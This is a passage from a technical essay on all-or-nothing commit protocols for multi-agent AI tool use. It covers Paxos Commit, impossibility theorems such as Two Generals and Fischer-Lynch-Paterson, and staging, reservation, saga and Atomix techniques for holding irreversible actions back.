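Bernstein and colleagues also describe a version that tolerates breaks in the network, in which a coordinator may decide only if it can reach a majority of the processes. With three agents and a coordinator, there are four processes, so if the third agent were cut off, it would have to wait while the other three processes could safely commit. This prevents some agents from committing while others abort, but it allows blocking again, and there are proofs that no protocol can avoid blocking entirely when messages may be lost.

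Gray and Lamport knew of no three-phase protocol with a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. They complained that Bernstein and colleagues don't explain what a participant should do if two processes both claim to be the current coordinator. They argued that ensuring this never happens is as hard as solving the commit problem itself.

### Paxos Commit

Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, remains correct even if there are two coordinators. It records the votes on machines called acceptors. To tolerate the failure of *F* acceptors, it needs 2*F* + 1 of them, so three for one failure and five for two. The acceptors can be plain servers that don't run an AI model.

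Each agent sends its vote to the acceptors, and the vote counts once a majority of them (*F* + 1) have recorded it in the same round. A leader, which takes over most of the coordinator's role, commits the plan if every agent has a yes vote that counts. If the leader crashes, another process can replace it and read the votes from the acceptors.

This works because any two majorities share at least one member. Suppose there are three acceptors, A, B and C, and the third agent's yes reaches A and B before the leader and A both crash. A new leader starts a later round and asks B and C what they have recorded. B reports the yes, and the new leader has to keep it because a majority may already have recorded it.

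If the yes had reached only A, then B and C would have nothing to report, and the new leader could record a no on the agent's behalf. From then on, B and C ignore anything from the earlier round, so the yes on A can never gain a majority. Two rival leaders may delay each other for a while, but they can't reach different results for the same vote.

A deadline that is too short therefore does much less harm than in three-phase commit. If the third agent is just slow, the leader may record a no vote for it, and the company loses the plan but isn't left with one that is only partly carried out. For agents with unpredictable response times, this seems a better reason to use Paxos Commit than its shorter waits.

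With *F* = 0, there is one acceptor, which also serves as the leader, and Gray and Lamport show that the protocol then becomes two-phase commit, with the same messages. If that machine fails, every participant that has voted yes may have to wait. Protecting against one such failure, with *F* = 1, takes fairly few extra messages. With five participants, and with participants and acceptors sharing machines where possible, Paxos Commit takes 17 messages, compared with 12 for two-phase commit.

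Paxos Commit solves the problem of a lost coordinator, as long as a leader and *F* + 1 acceptors can communicate. If too many acceptors are down, the participants wait as before. A prepared agent that is cut off from the acceptors also waits, even if the rest of the group has finished.

Paxos Commit does little about a participant that never votes. The leader records a no vote for that participant and the plan aborts, so one silent agent stops the plan just as a refusal would. Gray and Lamport state explicitly that fault tolerance here means only that one failure can't prevent a decision. The decision may still be to abort, and adding acceptors won't change that.

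It also can't deal with a prepared participant that won't act, because, like two-phase commit, it assumes that a process either works correctly or stops. If the third agent votes yes, learns of the commit and then declines to file the declaration, the acceptors have a correct record of its vote, but the plan still ends as 110.

### What waiting costs when participants think for minutes

Participants also hold resources during ordinary waits, when nothing has failed. *Position* (2026), which argues that designers of multi-agent systems should prioritize controlling concurrent access, says that a database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes. It argues that locks designed for database transactions block other agents for unacceptably long when held while a model reasons. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026)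 points out that while an agent reasons, the information it has read is neither locked nor easy to recheck. An agent therefore risks either delaying others by locking what it reads or voting on outdated information by leaving it unlocked.

In two-phase commit, the first agent to vote yes has to stay prepared until the slowest agent has voted. If the second agent voted immediately and the third needed five minutes to check the new supplier, the 40,000 euros would stay earmarked for those five minutes. The coordinator can avoid much of this wait by calling the vote only after every agent has finished its checks.

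Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (*CoAgent*, 2026) measured what happens when agents hold locks while they think. They gave each of five office tasks and five tasks on a live computing cluster a second agent whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each pair ten times under every method they compared. With locking, an agent reserves whatever it reads or changes until it has finished. With abort and retry, agents work freely, but an agent whose information has gone out of date must start again.

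| Method | Speed compared with one agent after the other | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly |
| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times | 0.95 aborts per run, and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged a warning in 5 of 100 runs |

Locking removed nearly all the benefit of having two agents work at once. The agents read widely when they started and locked everything they read, so they were likely to deadlock as soon as both tried to change something. In a deadlock, each agent holds something the other needs, and neither can continue. In one run that Lyu and colleagues traced in detail, an agent sat idle for about 21 seconds and lost all its earlier work. The pair took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for doing the tasks one after the other.

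These experiments tested locks rather than commit votes, and the agents ran on a low-cost model. Lyu and colleagues also chose pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict, so the average company would see fewer deadlocks. But a prepared participant holds its locks in the same way, and if the coordinator crashes, it could easily wait longer than 21 seconds.

Letting agents talk beforehand may not be enough to prevent deadlocks. *DPBench* (2026) tests groups of language models that have to claim shared resources at the same moment. A single round of messages just before they acted did not significantly reduce deadlocks over 30 runs. It is more dependable to follow an old rule from operating systems and have every agent claim resources in the same fixed order, so that no circle of waiting agents can form.

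CoAgent avoids most waiting by giving each agent a fixed rank at the start. Agents act without locks, and when one changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies that agent. The notified agent judges whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on it. In the traced run, the repair took 6.4 seconds and the pair finished in 32.8 seconds. If changes land in the wrong order, the system reverses them and reapplies them in rank order. It can do this because each tool comes with a way to undo its effect.

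No such undo exists for payments and external email, so CoAgent goes back to waiting. It refuses the call until every earlier-ranked agent has committed, then notifies the calling agent that it may go ahead. If the second agent in the supplier plan ranked last, its deposit would stay in the account until the other two had finished, and could stay there indefinitely if one of them never did. The ranking puts separate tasks in order, but it has no rule that lets one agent's refusal cancel the others' work.

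## What the impossibility results prove

Every protocol so far either makes a prepared participant wait or risks carrying out only part of the plan, and better engineering can't remove that choice. Since 1975, researchers have proved several theorems about what no commit protocol can guarantee. Each theorem depends on particular assumptions about messages, crashes and time, so together they don't rule out all-or-nothing action in general. A company has to check which of these assumptions fit its own agents.

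| Result | What may go wrong | Assumption about time | What no protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Generals | Messages get lost | Everyone must decide by a deadline | That nobody acts alone, unless nobody ever acts |
| Agreement with one crash | One process stops | Any step or message may take any length of time | That a decision ever comes |
| Non-blocking commitment | Processes stop | The same | That working participants always decide, and abort only after a refusal or a crash |
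| Network splits | Messages between two groups get lost | None needed | That no participant has to wait for a repair |
| Independent recovery | Several processes stop | None needed | That a restarted participant can decide from its own log |

All five results assume that participants follow the protocol for as long as they are running. The impossibility of fair exchange is a separate result about participants who may cheat.

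### Two Generals and the last message

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the oldest of these results in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example. Gray retold it in 1978 with two generals on separate hilltops. The generals win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

The supplier plan raises the same problem if it has a deadline. Suppose the old supplier stops accepting cancellations at midnight, when the new supplier's offer also expires. The first agent should cancel only if the second pays, and the second should pay only if the first cancels. The link between them may lose any message.

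Suppose a protocol never lets either agent act alone but sometimes lets both act. Among the runs in which both act, take one in which the fewest messages arrive.

1. Look at the last message to arrive, and say that the first agent sent it to the second.
2. Nothing arrives afterwards, so the first agent gets no acknowledgement. It can't tell whether the message arrived, and it cancels the contract either way.
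3. The protocol never lets one agent act alone, so the second agent must pay even if the network loses that message.
4. Both agents therefore act in a run where one message fewer arrives. But the chosen run already had the fewest.

When messages can be lost, two agents can be sure of acting together only if both act without exchanging any messages, when neither knows that the other is willing. Since either may refuse, a protocol that never lets one agent act alone can never let either act. More acknowledgements don't help, because the sender of the last one can't know whether it arrived.

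Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain the result in terms of what each agent knows about the other. When the first message arrives, the second agent knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows it. An acknowledgement tells the first agent this, but then the second doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other agent knows. They prove that a guaranteed joint attack needs every level at once, a state they call common knowledge, and that no number of messages over an unreliable link can create it.

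They also show that relaxing the timing doesn't help much. If the network can lose messages permanently, no protocol can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too. If every message arrives but can take any length of time, the generals still can't achieve common knowledge. Letting participants act at different times therefore helps two-phase commit cope with the problem, but isn't enough to get around it. Dahlin's *CS 439* lecture notes introduce two-phase commit as a solution to a related problem, in which two machines either both do something or both don't, but not necessarily at the same moment. The protocol also relies on someone repairing the link and on the participants being able to wait until then, which they can't do with a midnight deadline.

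### What a gamble can buy

If a guarantee is impossible, the agents could accept a small risk of acting alone. Varghese and Lynch worked out how small that risk can be. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* re-examines their protocol (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026). The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One agent draws a random whole number *k* from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Each agent also tracks its level, which starts at 0. The level reaches 1 when the agent has heard from everyone, 2 when it knows that everyone has reached 1, and so on. After the last round, an agent acts if it knows that everyone was willing and its level is at least *k*.

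If every message arrives, everyone reaches level *R* and acts. If some get lost, the agents' final levels can differ by one. The agents then disagree only if *k* equals the higher level, for example if one agent has reached level 7, the other 6, and *k* is 7. The losses can't depend on *k*, because the model assumes that whatever causes them can't read the messages. The risk of one agent acting alone is therefore at most 1/*R*, which is 10 per cent for ten rounds. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes 100 rounds.

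Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can get the risk below 1/(*R* + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum have raised that limit to 1/*R*, so Varghese and Lynch's protocol is the best possible. The proof builds a chain of runs from one in which no messages arrive to one in which they all do. Each run looks the same as the next to one of the agents, so that agent's chance of acting is the same in both. The other agent's chance can differ from it by at most the risk of disagreement. The chance of acting must rise from 0 to 1 along the chain, which is too short for every step to be smaller than 1/*R*.

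These limits apply to the worst possible pattern of message losses, and losses on ordinary networks are less severe. Suppose a link loses one message in ten, independently of the others, and the first agent has already received the second's yes. The first agent can send its go-ahead five times and then cancel the contract. The second agent pays if any copy arrives, and the chance that none does is 1 in 100,000. But a real outage tends to lose all five copies together, so it would be safer for the company to send them by different routes.

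If either agent is unwilling at the start, neither can know that both were willing, so neither acts, whatever *k* is and whichever messages get lost. The risk in the gamble therefore applies only to plans that both agents support.

### Agreement when one process may crash

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves the best-known theorem in this field, that no deterministic agreement protocol is certain to finish in an asynchronous system if one process may crash. In an asynchronous system, a message may take any length of time, a process may run at any speed, and no process has a synchronised clock or any way to detect a crash. The theorem holds even if every message arrives correctly and exactly once, at most one process crashes, and only some process has to decide eventually.

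"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" uses transaction commit as the main example of an agreement problem in its introduction. In the supplier plan, a moment is undecided if the run could still end in either commit or abort, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof shows that a run can start undecided and stay that way forever.

When a run begins, both commit and abort can still be possible. Suppose all three agents are about to vote yes. If nothing goes wrong, the plan commits. But the third agent might stop before it sends anything. The others can't distinguish this from a run in which the third agent was about to refuse when it stopped, and in that run they must not commit. If the protocol is certain to finish, they must therefore eventually abort in both runs. Fischer and colleagues prove the general case by comparing starting positions that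 differ in only one process's input.

The harder step is to show that no single message has to settle the matter. Suppose that delivering a certain message to the second agent always settled the outcome, however long the network delayed it. Then there would have to be some other step that changed which outcome the message settled. If the message arrived just before that step, the plan would abort, and if it arrived just after, the plan would commit. There are two possibilities:

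- A different agent takes the other step. The two events then happen in different places and don't affect each other, so the system ends up in the same state in either order. It can't be bound for abort in one case and commit in the other.
- The second agent itself takes the other step. Suppose it pauses before doing either. The remaining processes can't tell a pause from a crash, so they must reach a decision without it. When it resumes, it can still do the two things in either order, and one of those orders leads to the opposite outcome.

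Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so the network can always deliver the message at some moment that leaves the outcome undecided. It can then do the same with every later message. In the resulting endless run, every process keeps getting its turn and every message eventually arrives, but no process ever decides. The protocol fails to finish even though nothing crashes, because it has to allow for the possibility of a crash.

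It follows that every commit protocol for such a system has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", in which one slow process can make all the others wait indefinitely. In two-phase commit, this is the period in which a prepared participant waits for the coordinator. A single coordinator that aborts whenever a vote is late avoids the problem as long as it keeps running. If another process may take over from it, the two again have to solve an agreement problem, this time over what the first one decided.

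The assumption of unlimited delay fits AI agents better than it fits databases, because a model call has no firm upper limit on how long it takes. The theorem covers only deterministic protocols, and agents are not deterministic, but a model's randomness doesn't help by itself. Randomised protocols escape the theorem by tossing coins to break a tie between commit and abort, so that network delays can't prolong the tie forever. Random variation in an agent's wording or vote doesn't break the tie in this way.

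Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result points to a need for more realistic assumptions about timing or for weaker requirements, and doesn't show that such problems can't be solved in practice. They also gave a protocol that always finishes if more than half of the processes are running at the start and none of those crashes partway, so an agent that never starts does less harm than one that stops in the middle.

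### Why commitment can be harder than consensus

Non-blocking commitment can require more than consensus because a commit protocol can't commit without every member's vote, while a majority can reach consensus with a member missing. The usual definition, given by Guerraoui and Wang, keeps the rule that a unanimous yes must lead to commit if nothing fails, and adds that every process that keeps running must decide, even if others crash. Together, these rules forbid an abort unless someone has refused or something has actually failed.

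Such a protocol would have to tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Suppose the three agents had one that worked in an asynchronous system. They could use it to run an endless series of empty plans and always vote yes. As long as no agent crashes, every plan must commit, however slow the agents are. If the third agent crashes, it stops voting, and the next plan must abort. An abort would therefore prove that an agent had crashed. But delays in an asynchronous system have no limit, so the other agents can't tell whether an agent has crashed or is only slow.

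Researchers describe this kind of information with failure detectors, services that report to each process which others seem to have crashed. A detector for consensus can be wrong for a while. One called Omega only has to name a leader, and must eventually name the same working process to everyone. According to *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (2015), a version of Omega is a weakest detector that makes consensus possible, so any other detector that does so provides at least as much information. Following earlier work by Hadzilacos and Guerraoui comparing consensus with commitment, Delporte-Gallet and colleagues established in 2004 what commitment requires. Part of it is an alarm that must never go off, even at first, unless a process has crashed, and must eventually reach every working process if one has.

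Guerraoui also showed that the extra difficulty disappears if participants may abort because they merely suspect a crash. The agents can then build a commit protocol from any consensus protocol:

1. Each agent sends its vote to all the others.
2. It waits for each of their votes, or until its detector reports that the missing agent seems to have crashed.
3. If it has a yes from everyone, it proposes commit. Otherwise it proposes abort.
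4. The agents run the consensus protocol on these proposals and follow the result.

Suppose the third agent votes yes after six minutes, but the first agent's detector times out after five, so the first agent proposes abort. The second agent, whose detector has a longer timeout, receives all the votes and proposes commit. Consensus may pick either outcome, and all the agents will follow the same one. Both are acceptable, because the second agent had a yes from everyone before it proposed commit, and an abort only loses the company an attempt that could have succeeded.

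This suits irreversible actions because a needless abort does far less harm than a wrong commit. If a detector wrongly suspects the third agent, the contract, the money and the truck stay where they were, and the company can usually try again. A protocol that committed without the third agent's vote could leave the company with a paid deposit and no goods. The strict definition is aimed at preventing needless aborts, which matter more to a bank running thousands of transactions a second than to a company changing suppliers once.

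The trade has drawbacks. If the third agent always needs six minutes and the deadline stays at five, the plan may abort every time. A detector can avoid this by lengthening its deadline whenever an agent it reported as failed turns out to be slow. A needless abort does more harm when the plan can't be retried, for instance if the new supplier's offer expires tonight. The agents also still need to reach consensus at the end, so the theorem of Fischer and colleagues still applies.

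Under some definitions, the strict rules already allow the abort without any relaxation, because a deadline that is too short counts as a failure. *Distributed Recovery* defines failure this way. Much of the gap between commitment and consensus therefore depends on whether a late answer counts as a failure.

### Network splits and restarts

With good clocks and no lost messages, the surviving participants can avoid waiting, as three-phase commit shows. But even with perfect clocks, a communication failure can always leave some participant waiting for a repair, and no protocol can guarantee that a crashed participant will be able to decide by itself after it restarts. *The Bad News Theorems*, a short University of Washington teaching note, states both results for every possible commit protocol.

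The last-message argument proves the result about communication failures. Suppose every agent could reach a decision without waiting for a repair, however many messages the network lost. The agents would have to commit if all three voted yes and nothing failed, and abort if no messages arrived. Removing messages one at a time from the end of the successful run turns the first case into the second. At some point, losing a single message would have to change the decision, and the agent that sent it couldn't know it was lost.

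Skeen and Stonebraker (1983) showed in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* that whether a protocol can avoid blocking when the network splits depends on what happens to undelivered messages. If the network loses them, which is the pessimistic case, no protocol can guarantee that every participant avoids waiting. In the optimistic case, the network returns each undelivered message to its sender. The sender of the last message then knows whether it arrived, which removes the uncertainty that the impossibility proof relies on. A protocol can then handle one clean split into two groups without blocking, but not several splits at once.

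Agents will mostly face the pessimistic case. *Distributed Recovery* points out that a notice of non-delivery can itself get lost, so its sender would need a notice too, and so on without end. Its protocols therefore assume that undelivered messages vanish. When a call to an outside service fails, the agent often gets an error, which resembles a returned message. This puts the agent in the optimistic case only if the service guarantees that an error means nothing happened, because a service can also return an error after accepting a payment.

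The result about restarts has a short proof of its own. Suppose every agent could decide after a crash from its own log alone.

- Before the agents vote, each log has to lead to abort, because nobody may commit without that agent's yes.
- Once the plan has committed, each log has to lead to commit.
- The logs are on separate machines, so nothing makes them all change at the same instant. At some point the first agent's log leads to commit and the third agent's still leads to abort.
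- If both crash at that point, they restart and make opposite decisions.

The argument applies only when two agents are down at the same time. Skeen and Stonebraker identified the kinds of failure for which a site can recover independently, without asking others for the outcome. Simultaneous crashes are unlikely in a database whose sites are in different cities, but they could be fairly common in a team of agents, because agents that all call the same model provider will all stop when that provider has an outage. A company can reduce the risk by running the commit protocol and storing its logs on servers that don't depend on the model. A restarted agent will still have to get the outcome from elsewhere, so at least one copy of the decision should be stored where the agent can reach it.

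### From "impossible" to "not worth attempting"

These proofs do not establish that all-or-nothing action is impossible, or that a company should let its agents act and repair the damage afterwards. Those conclusions would follow only if the theorems covered refusals and predicted half-finished plans, their assumptions held in practice, and a protocol without a guarantee were worthless.

The impossibility theorems concern silence and lost messages. The coordinator cancels the plan if it receives a refusal, and if the network loses the refusal, the plan still can't commit because a vote is missing. An agent can therefore block the plan without sending anything. Failures can delay the news that the plan is off, and the other two agents stay prepared until they hear it. An agent that has already voted yes can no longer block the plan by withholding its vote.

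Researchers distinguish safety, which means that nothing forbidden (here, a half-finished plan) ever happens, from liveness, which means that something required eventually does. Bushkov and Guerraoui, in *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing*, read the theorem of Fischer and colleagues as showing that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee both. A protocol can therefore stay safe if it gives up only the guarantee of finishing, as does Paxos, the consensus algorithm behind Paxos Commit. According to *Chapter 7* (2025), a blog post that rereads the chapter by Bernstein and colleagues, Paxos stays safe however many messages the network delays or loses, and makes progress whenever the network works well for long enough. The results on splits and restarts don't rule out safety either, because a participant that doesn't know the outcome can wait. Two Generals is the exception, because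 when the deadline makes waiting impossible, the company has to choose between risking a half-finished plan and not acting at all.

Safe decisions don't guarantee an all-or-nothing result, however. Suppose the coordinator records a commit and the first two agents act, but the link to the third agent stays down. The third agent correctly waits, and no agent has made a wrong decision. If the link never comes back, the plan still ends as 110. The outcome depends on how long each action stays possible compared with how long an outage might last. If the third agent can file its declaration at any time in the next 30 days, a two-day outage only delays the goods. If it has to file by midnight, an outage that lasts past the deadline leaves the plan at 110, as in the generals' problem.

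The assumptions about time are the easiest to relax. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* (Aspnes) lists four ways around the theorem of Fischer and colleagues: randomisation, extra assumptions about timing, failure detectors and stronger means of synchronisation. *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* (Lamport and Fischer, 1982) shows that commitment is possible when the time limits hold and processes fail only by crashing. Tolerating *k* crashes can take *k* + 1 message delays, so a plan that must survive two crashes may need three. Real networks usually keep to such limits, but not always. *Chapter 7* criticises the textbook for assuming limits that even modern data centres can't guarantee, and for never mentioning the 1985 theorem. Better timing also doesn't solve the problem of lost messages, since the Two Generals result holds even when everyone acts in perfectly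 timed rounds.

Voting before acting can still be useful without a guarantee, because the theorems show that a bad run exists but not how often one happens. As an invented example, suppose the third agent refuses in one plan out of 20, and that in one plan out of 10,000 an outage after the decision lasts so long that some action is no longer possible. If the first two agents act without waiting for a vote, refusals alone leave about 500 plans in 10,000 half-done. If all three vote first, and the third agent has its evidence by then, about one plan in 10,000 ends half-done, so a company that gave up on voting because of that one plan would be accepting about 499 more. Agents whose objections come mostly after the vote would do much worse.

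## Keeping actions reversible until everyone has agreed

Voting before acting only helps if the agents can prepare for the vote without doing anything final. That depends on whether a later action can undo each action, and whether the agent can delay it until the group has decided. *Atomix* sorts the effects of tool calls by the same two properties, which give four combinations in the supplier plan.

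| | The agent can delay it | The agent can't delay it |
|---|---|---|
| **A later action can undo it** | Dispatching the truck, which the company can call back | Booking the last free slot at the port, which the company can give up for a fee |
| **Nothing can undo it** | Cancelling the old contract, paying the deposit | Asking the old supplier what it would cost to leave |

The bottom-right case is difficult because just asking the question reveals the company's plans. The company must either do without the answer or have the agents vote separately on whether to ask.

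Whether an action can be reversed depends on the service, since one supplier refunds deposits and another doesn't. A reversible action can also become irreversible while the group is still deliberating, for example if the port lets customers give up a slot only until Friday. An agent therefore needs to know each service's terms and when they change.

### Staging: prepare the action and hold it back

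Staging suits any action that can wait. The first agent writes the cancellation letter, the second completes the payment order and the third fills in the declaration, but none of them sends anything, so people outside the company see nothing. If the third agent refuses, the others delete their drafts and the plan ends as 000, so it doesn't matter that the deposit is non-refundable.

An agent that stages a call has to continue without the real reply. Atomix returns a notice that the call is queued. That is enough for an email, but the third agent might need the bank's payment reference for its declaration. It would then have to vote on the declaration without the reference, or the group would have to pay before the declaration was ready.

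Staging also doesn't stop the bank from declining the payment after the vote, or the new supplier from selling its goods to another customer in the meantime.

### Reservation: have the other side hold it open

A reservation is an outside service's promise to keep an action possible for a limited time. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) shows how to build an all-or-nothing plan from such promises with the Try-Confirm-Cancel pattern. Its example is a trip that needs seats on two airlines.

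1. **Try.** The client asks each service for a reservation and receives a link to it with an expiry time.
2. **Confirm.** Once the client has every reservation, it passes the links to a coordinator, which confirms them. Confirming twice has the same effect as confirming once, so the coordinator can safely repeat a request after a crash or a lost reply.
3. **Cancel.** If one service has nothing to offer, the client cancels the reservations it already has. If the client disappears, each reservation expires on its own.

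In the supplier plan, suppose the bank agrees to block the 40,000 euros until 18:00, and the customs office agrees to keep a provisional acceptance open until 17:30. If the third agent refuses at 17:00, the company releases both and pays at most a fee. The cancellation needs no reservation, so the first agent just stages it.

Unlike a prepared participant in two-phase commit, a service that has granted a reservation can withdraw on its own once the reservation expires. If it receives no confirmation by then, it always cancels, which is usually the safe result.

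But the expiry time brings back the deadline that caused the two generals to fail. Suppose the coordinator starts confirming at 17:29. The bank confirms at once, but the request to the customs office arrives at 17:31, after the acceptance has expired. The company has now paid for goods it may be unable to import. Pardon and Pautasso acknowledge that late confirmation can break atomicity, and that a person then has to sort out the result. Their coordinator reports this case differently from the one in which every reservation has expired, because in the latter case the plan has ended as 000.

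The coordinator can reduce the risk by giving up early. If confirming all the reservations might take ten minutes, including retries, the coordinator should abort any plan that isn't ready by 17:20. Some services may also grant a longer hold for a fee. An outage can still last longer than the time left on the holds and leave the plan half-finished.

Reservations reveal more to outsiders than staging does. The new supplier knows the company is interested and may turn away other buyers, and other passengers can't book a reserved seat. Pardon and Pautasso accept this, since their design guarantees all-or-nothing outcomes but doesn't hide unfinished plans.

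### Compensation: act first and make amends later

If a service offers no hold and the action can't wait, the agent can only act and try to repair the damage if the plan fails. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this approach for database transactions that run long enough to delay other transactions. A saga splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, and other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or compensating transactions run to amend what has already been done.

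Suppose a plan has steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, and the first two have compensations *C*₁ and *C*₂. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. If an agent refused late in the supplier plan, the second agent would ask for the money back. The first would then ask the old supplier to reinstate the contract, and either request may fail.

Even a full refund doesn't undo a payment. Suppose the deposit is refundable after all, and the company pays it on Monday and gets it back on Thursday. The company was without 40,000 euros for three days and may have missed another payment. The supplier may have bought material or turned away a customer. The bank keeps its fees, which come to about 400 euros if it charges half a per cent on each of the two currency exchanges. If the third agent's evidence is right, a firm that uses forced labour has also had the money for three days.

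A successful saga can end in a state that the company accepts, but this is not the same as never starting the plan, because outsiders see each step as soon as it completes and can act on it before any compensation runs.

| Technique | What outsiders see before the decision | What remains after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Nothing | Drafts to delete |
| Reservation | A hold with a time limit | A released hold, and perhaps a fee |
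| Compensation | The completed action | The action, the repair, and whatever others did in between |

Sagas do have an advantage for an agent that may object late, because it never has to promise anything in advance and can refuse until it acts. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas instead of two-phase commit for its multi-agent system, partly because agents in two-phase commit can end up blocked. But when an agent in a saga refuses late, the agents that went first have to undo their actions. The company can make this easier by putting the actions that are hardest to undo at the end, although only one action can come last.

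### How Atomix decides when an action may become final

Atomix combines staging and compensation, choosing between them by the type of effect. Suppose it runs the supplier plan as a single transaction.

1. **Execute.** The agents call their tools through adapters, which are short pieces of code written for each tool. An adapter records what the call reads, what it may change and what type of effect it has. Atomix books the truck at once, because the company can cancel the booking, and the agent receives the haulier's real confirmation. It holds the contract cancellation and the payment at their adapters.
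2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the orchestrator, which is the program that runs the agents, declares the list of reads and effects complete. If an agent tries to add something later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Check for earlier conflicting work.** Atomix numbers transactions in order. Suppose the supplier plan is number 12, and number 9 is still paying wages from the same bank account. The supplier plan has to wait until number 9 finishes.
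4. **Settle.** Atomix sends the cancellation and the payment, and accepts the truck booking as final. If the transaction aborts instead, it discards the two calls it was holding and cancels the truck.

For the third step, Atomix keeps a number called a frontier for each resource. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to *e* only after every transaction numbered below *e* that touches the resource has finished. A transaction numbered *e* can settle only when the frontier of every resource it has read or may change is at least *e*. Atomix then checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. If paying the wages has reduced the balance that the second agent relied on, Atomix aborts the plan and tries again with the new balance.

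These steps do not include asking the agents whether they agree. However, Atomix lets a company add its own final check before settlement, and that check could include the coordinator's vote, so that a single no would abort the transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues rely on this check to determine whether a transaction makes sense. In their tests, Atomix committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions without such a check and none with a suitable one.

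The design also brings back some waiting, because an agent that hangs can delay every later plan that shares a resource with it until the orchestrator times out. Since Atomix releases irreversible actions one after another, the payment could still fail after the cancellation has gone out. The prototype runs as a single process on one machine, so its tests don't cover the network splits that caused problems for the commit protocols.

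### Five hundred messages that should not go out

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix holds irreversible actions back. They ran a workflow that included sending a message to a real receiving server, and made it fail for one of five reasons: a tool error, a timeout, outdated information, a veto at the final check, or the choice of a different plan when an agent was trying several at once. They tested each method 100 times for each reason, giving 500 trials per method in which the message should not have been sent.

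| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a rollback log | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the wrong effect class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so none succeeded by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs its calls again, failed after tool errors and timeouts. Compensation can't unsend an email, so it failed in every case except the veto.

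The percentages are a poor guide to how often messages would leak in practice. In each of the five situations, a method leaked either all 100 messages or none, so 400 out of 500 means that compensation failed in four of them. A different mix of failures would have given a different total.

The veto is the situation most like a refusal, and only the unprotected version sent anything in that case. Presumably the veto stopped the other versions before the message went out, so there was nothing to compensate for. This fits the supplier plan, where even a simple method can handle a refusal that arrives before anyone acts. The methods differ when something goes wrong later.

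Atomix's tie with Try-Confirm-Cancel shows that the result depends on holding the message back, whichever software does it. The tie also required someone to write the necessary code for the email tool. In a separate test, when Try-Confirm-Cancel covered only the database, it leaked the emails of every plan the agent had dropped. Mohammadi and colleagues put the code at about 50 lines per tool for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 17 for Atomix, so they mainly claim that Atomix takes less work to set up.

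The 300 messages sent with the wrong effect class are a more serious problem, because Atomix holds back only the actions its adapters declare irreversible. In another set of tests, 17 irreversible actions leaked in 200 trials with wrong effect classes, and 35 leaked in 200 trials with missing compensations, though Atomix raised an alert in the second case. Declaring too broad a set of resources only made transactions wait.

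### A tie with checkpoint replay

A further experiment measured how often agents finish their tasks when their tools keep failing. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, worked through 30 online-shop customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, and each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault. In one kind of fault, the tool did its work but the agent never received the reply. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished changes.

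Atomix achieved clean success on 57 per cent of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay on 53 per cent, a difference of one task. Six other methods, including compensation and Try-Confirm-Cancel, achieved between 0 and 7 per cent. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs per method and faults in 10 per cent of calls, Atomix reached 59 per cent and checkpoint replay 54 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. Most methods reached only 60 per cent on ten tasks without faults, so Atomix and checkpoint replay were probably close to the most the model could achieve.

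Because of the tie, a company that already uses checkpoints and looks only at completed tasks would have no reason to switch to Atomix. It would keep using the method that sent 200 of the 500 invalid messages. An agent can safely repeat the shop's tool calls, but not the deposit.

Mohammadi and colleagues combined the two problems by having four agents compete to change the same two orders and send a confirmation after each change. With a fault rate of 30 per cent, 65 per cent of Atomix's runs were entirely clean, against 25 per cent for checkpoint replay. Three other methods reached 62 or 63 per cent, including Try-Confirm-Cancel and a plain lock on the whole workflow. A company that already uses one of those three would gain little safety by switching to Atomix, although the lock makes agents wait and Try-Confirm-Cancel needs more code.

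### Who decides what can be undone

All these methods depend on knowing which actions can be undone. In Atomix, a programmer writes this into the adapter. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also relies on declarations, which list what each tool reads, writes and sends out, and which approvals it needs. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM pairs every operation with a compensation and relies heavily on language models to plan and check the work. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a declaration first and queries a model if it finds none.

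| System | Who decides how to undo an action | What happens to an email before the group has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomix* | The programmer who writes the adapter | The system holds it |
| Chen and colleagues | Declarations for each tool | The system holds it |
| Chang and Geng | Mostly a language model | The agent sends it |
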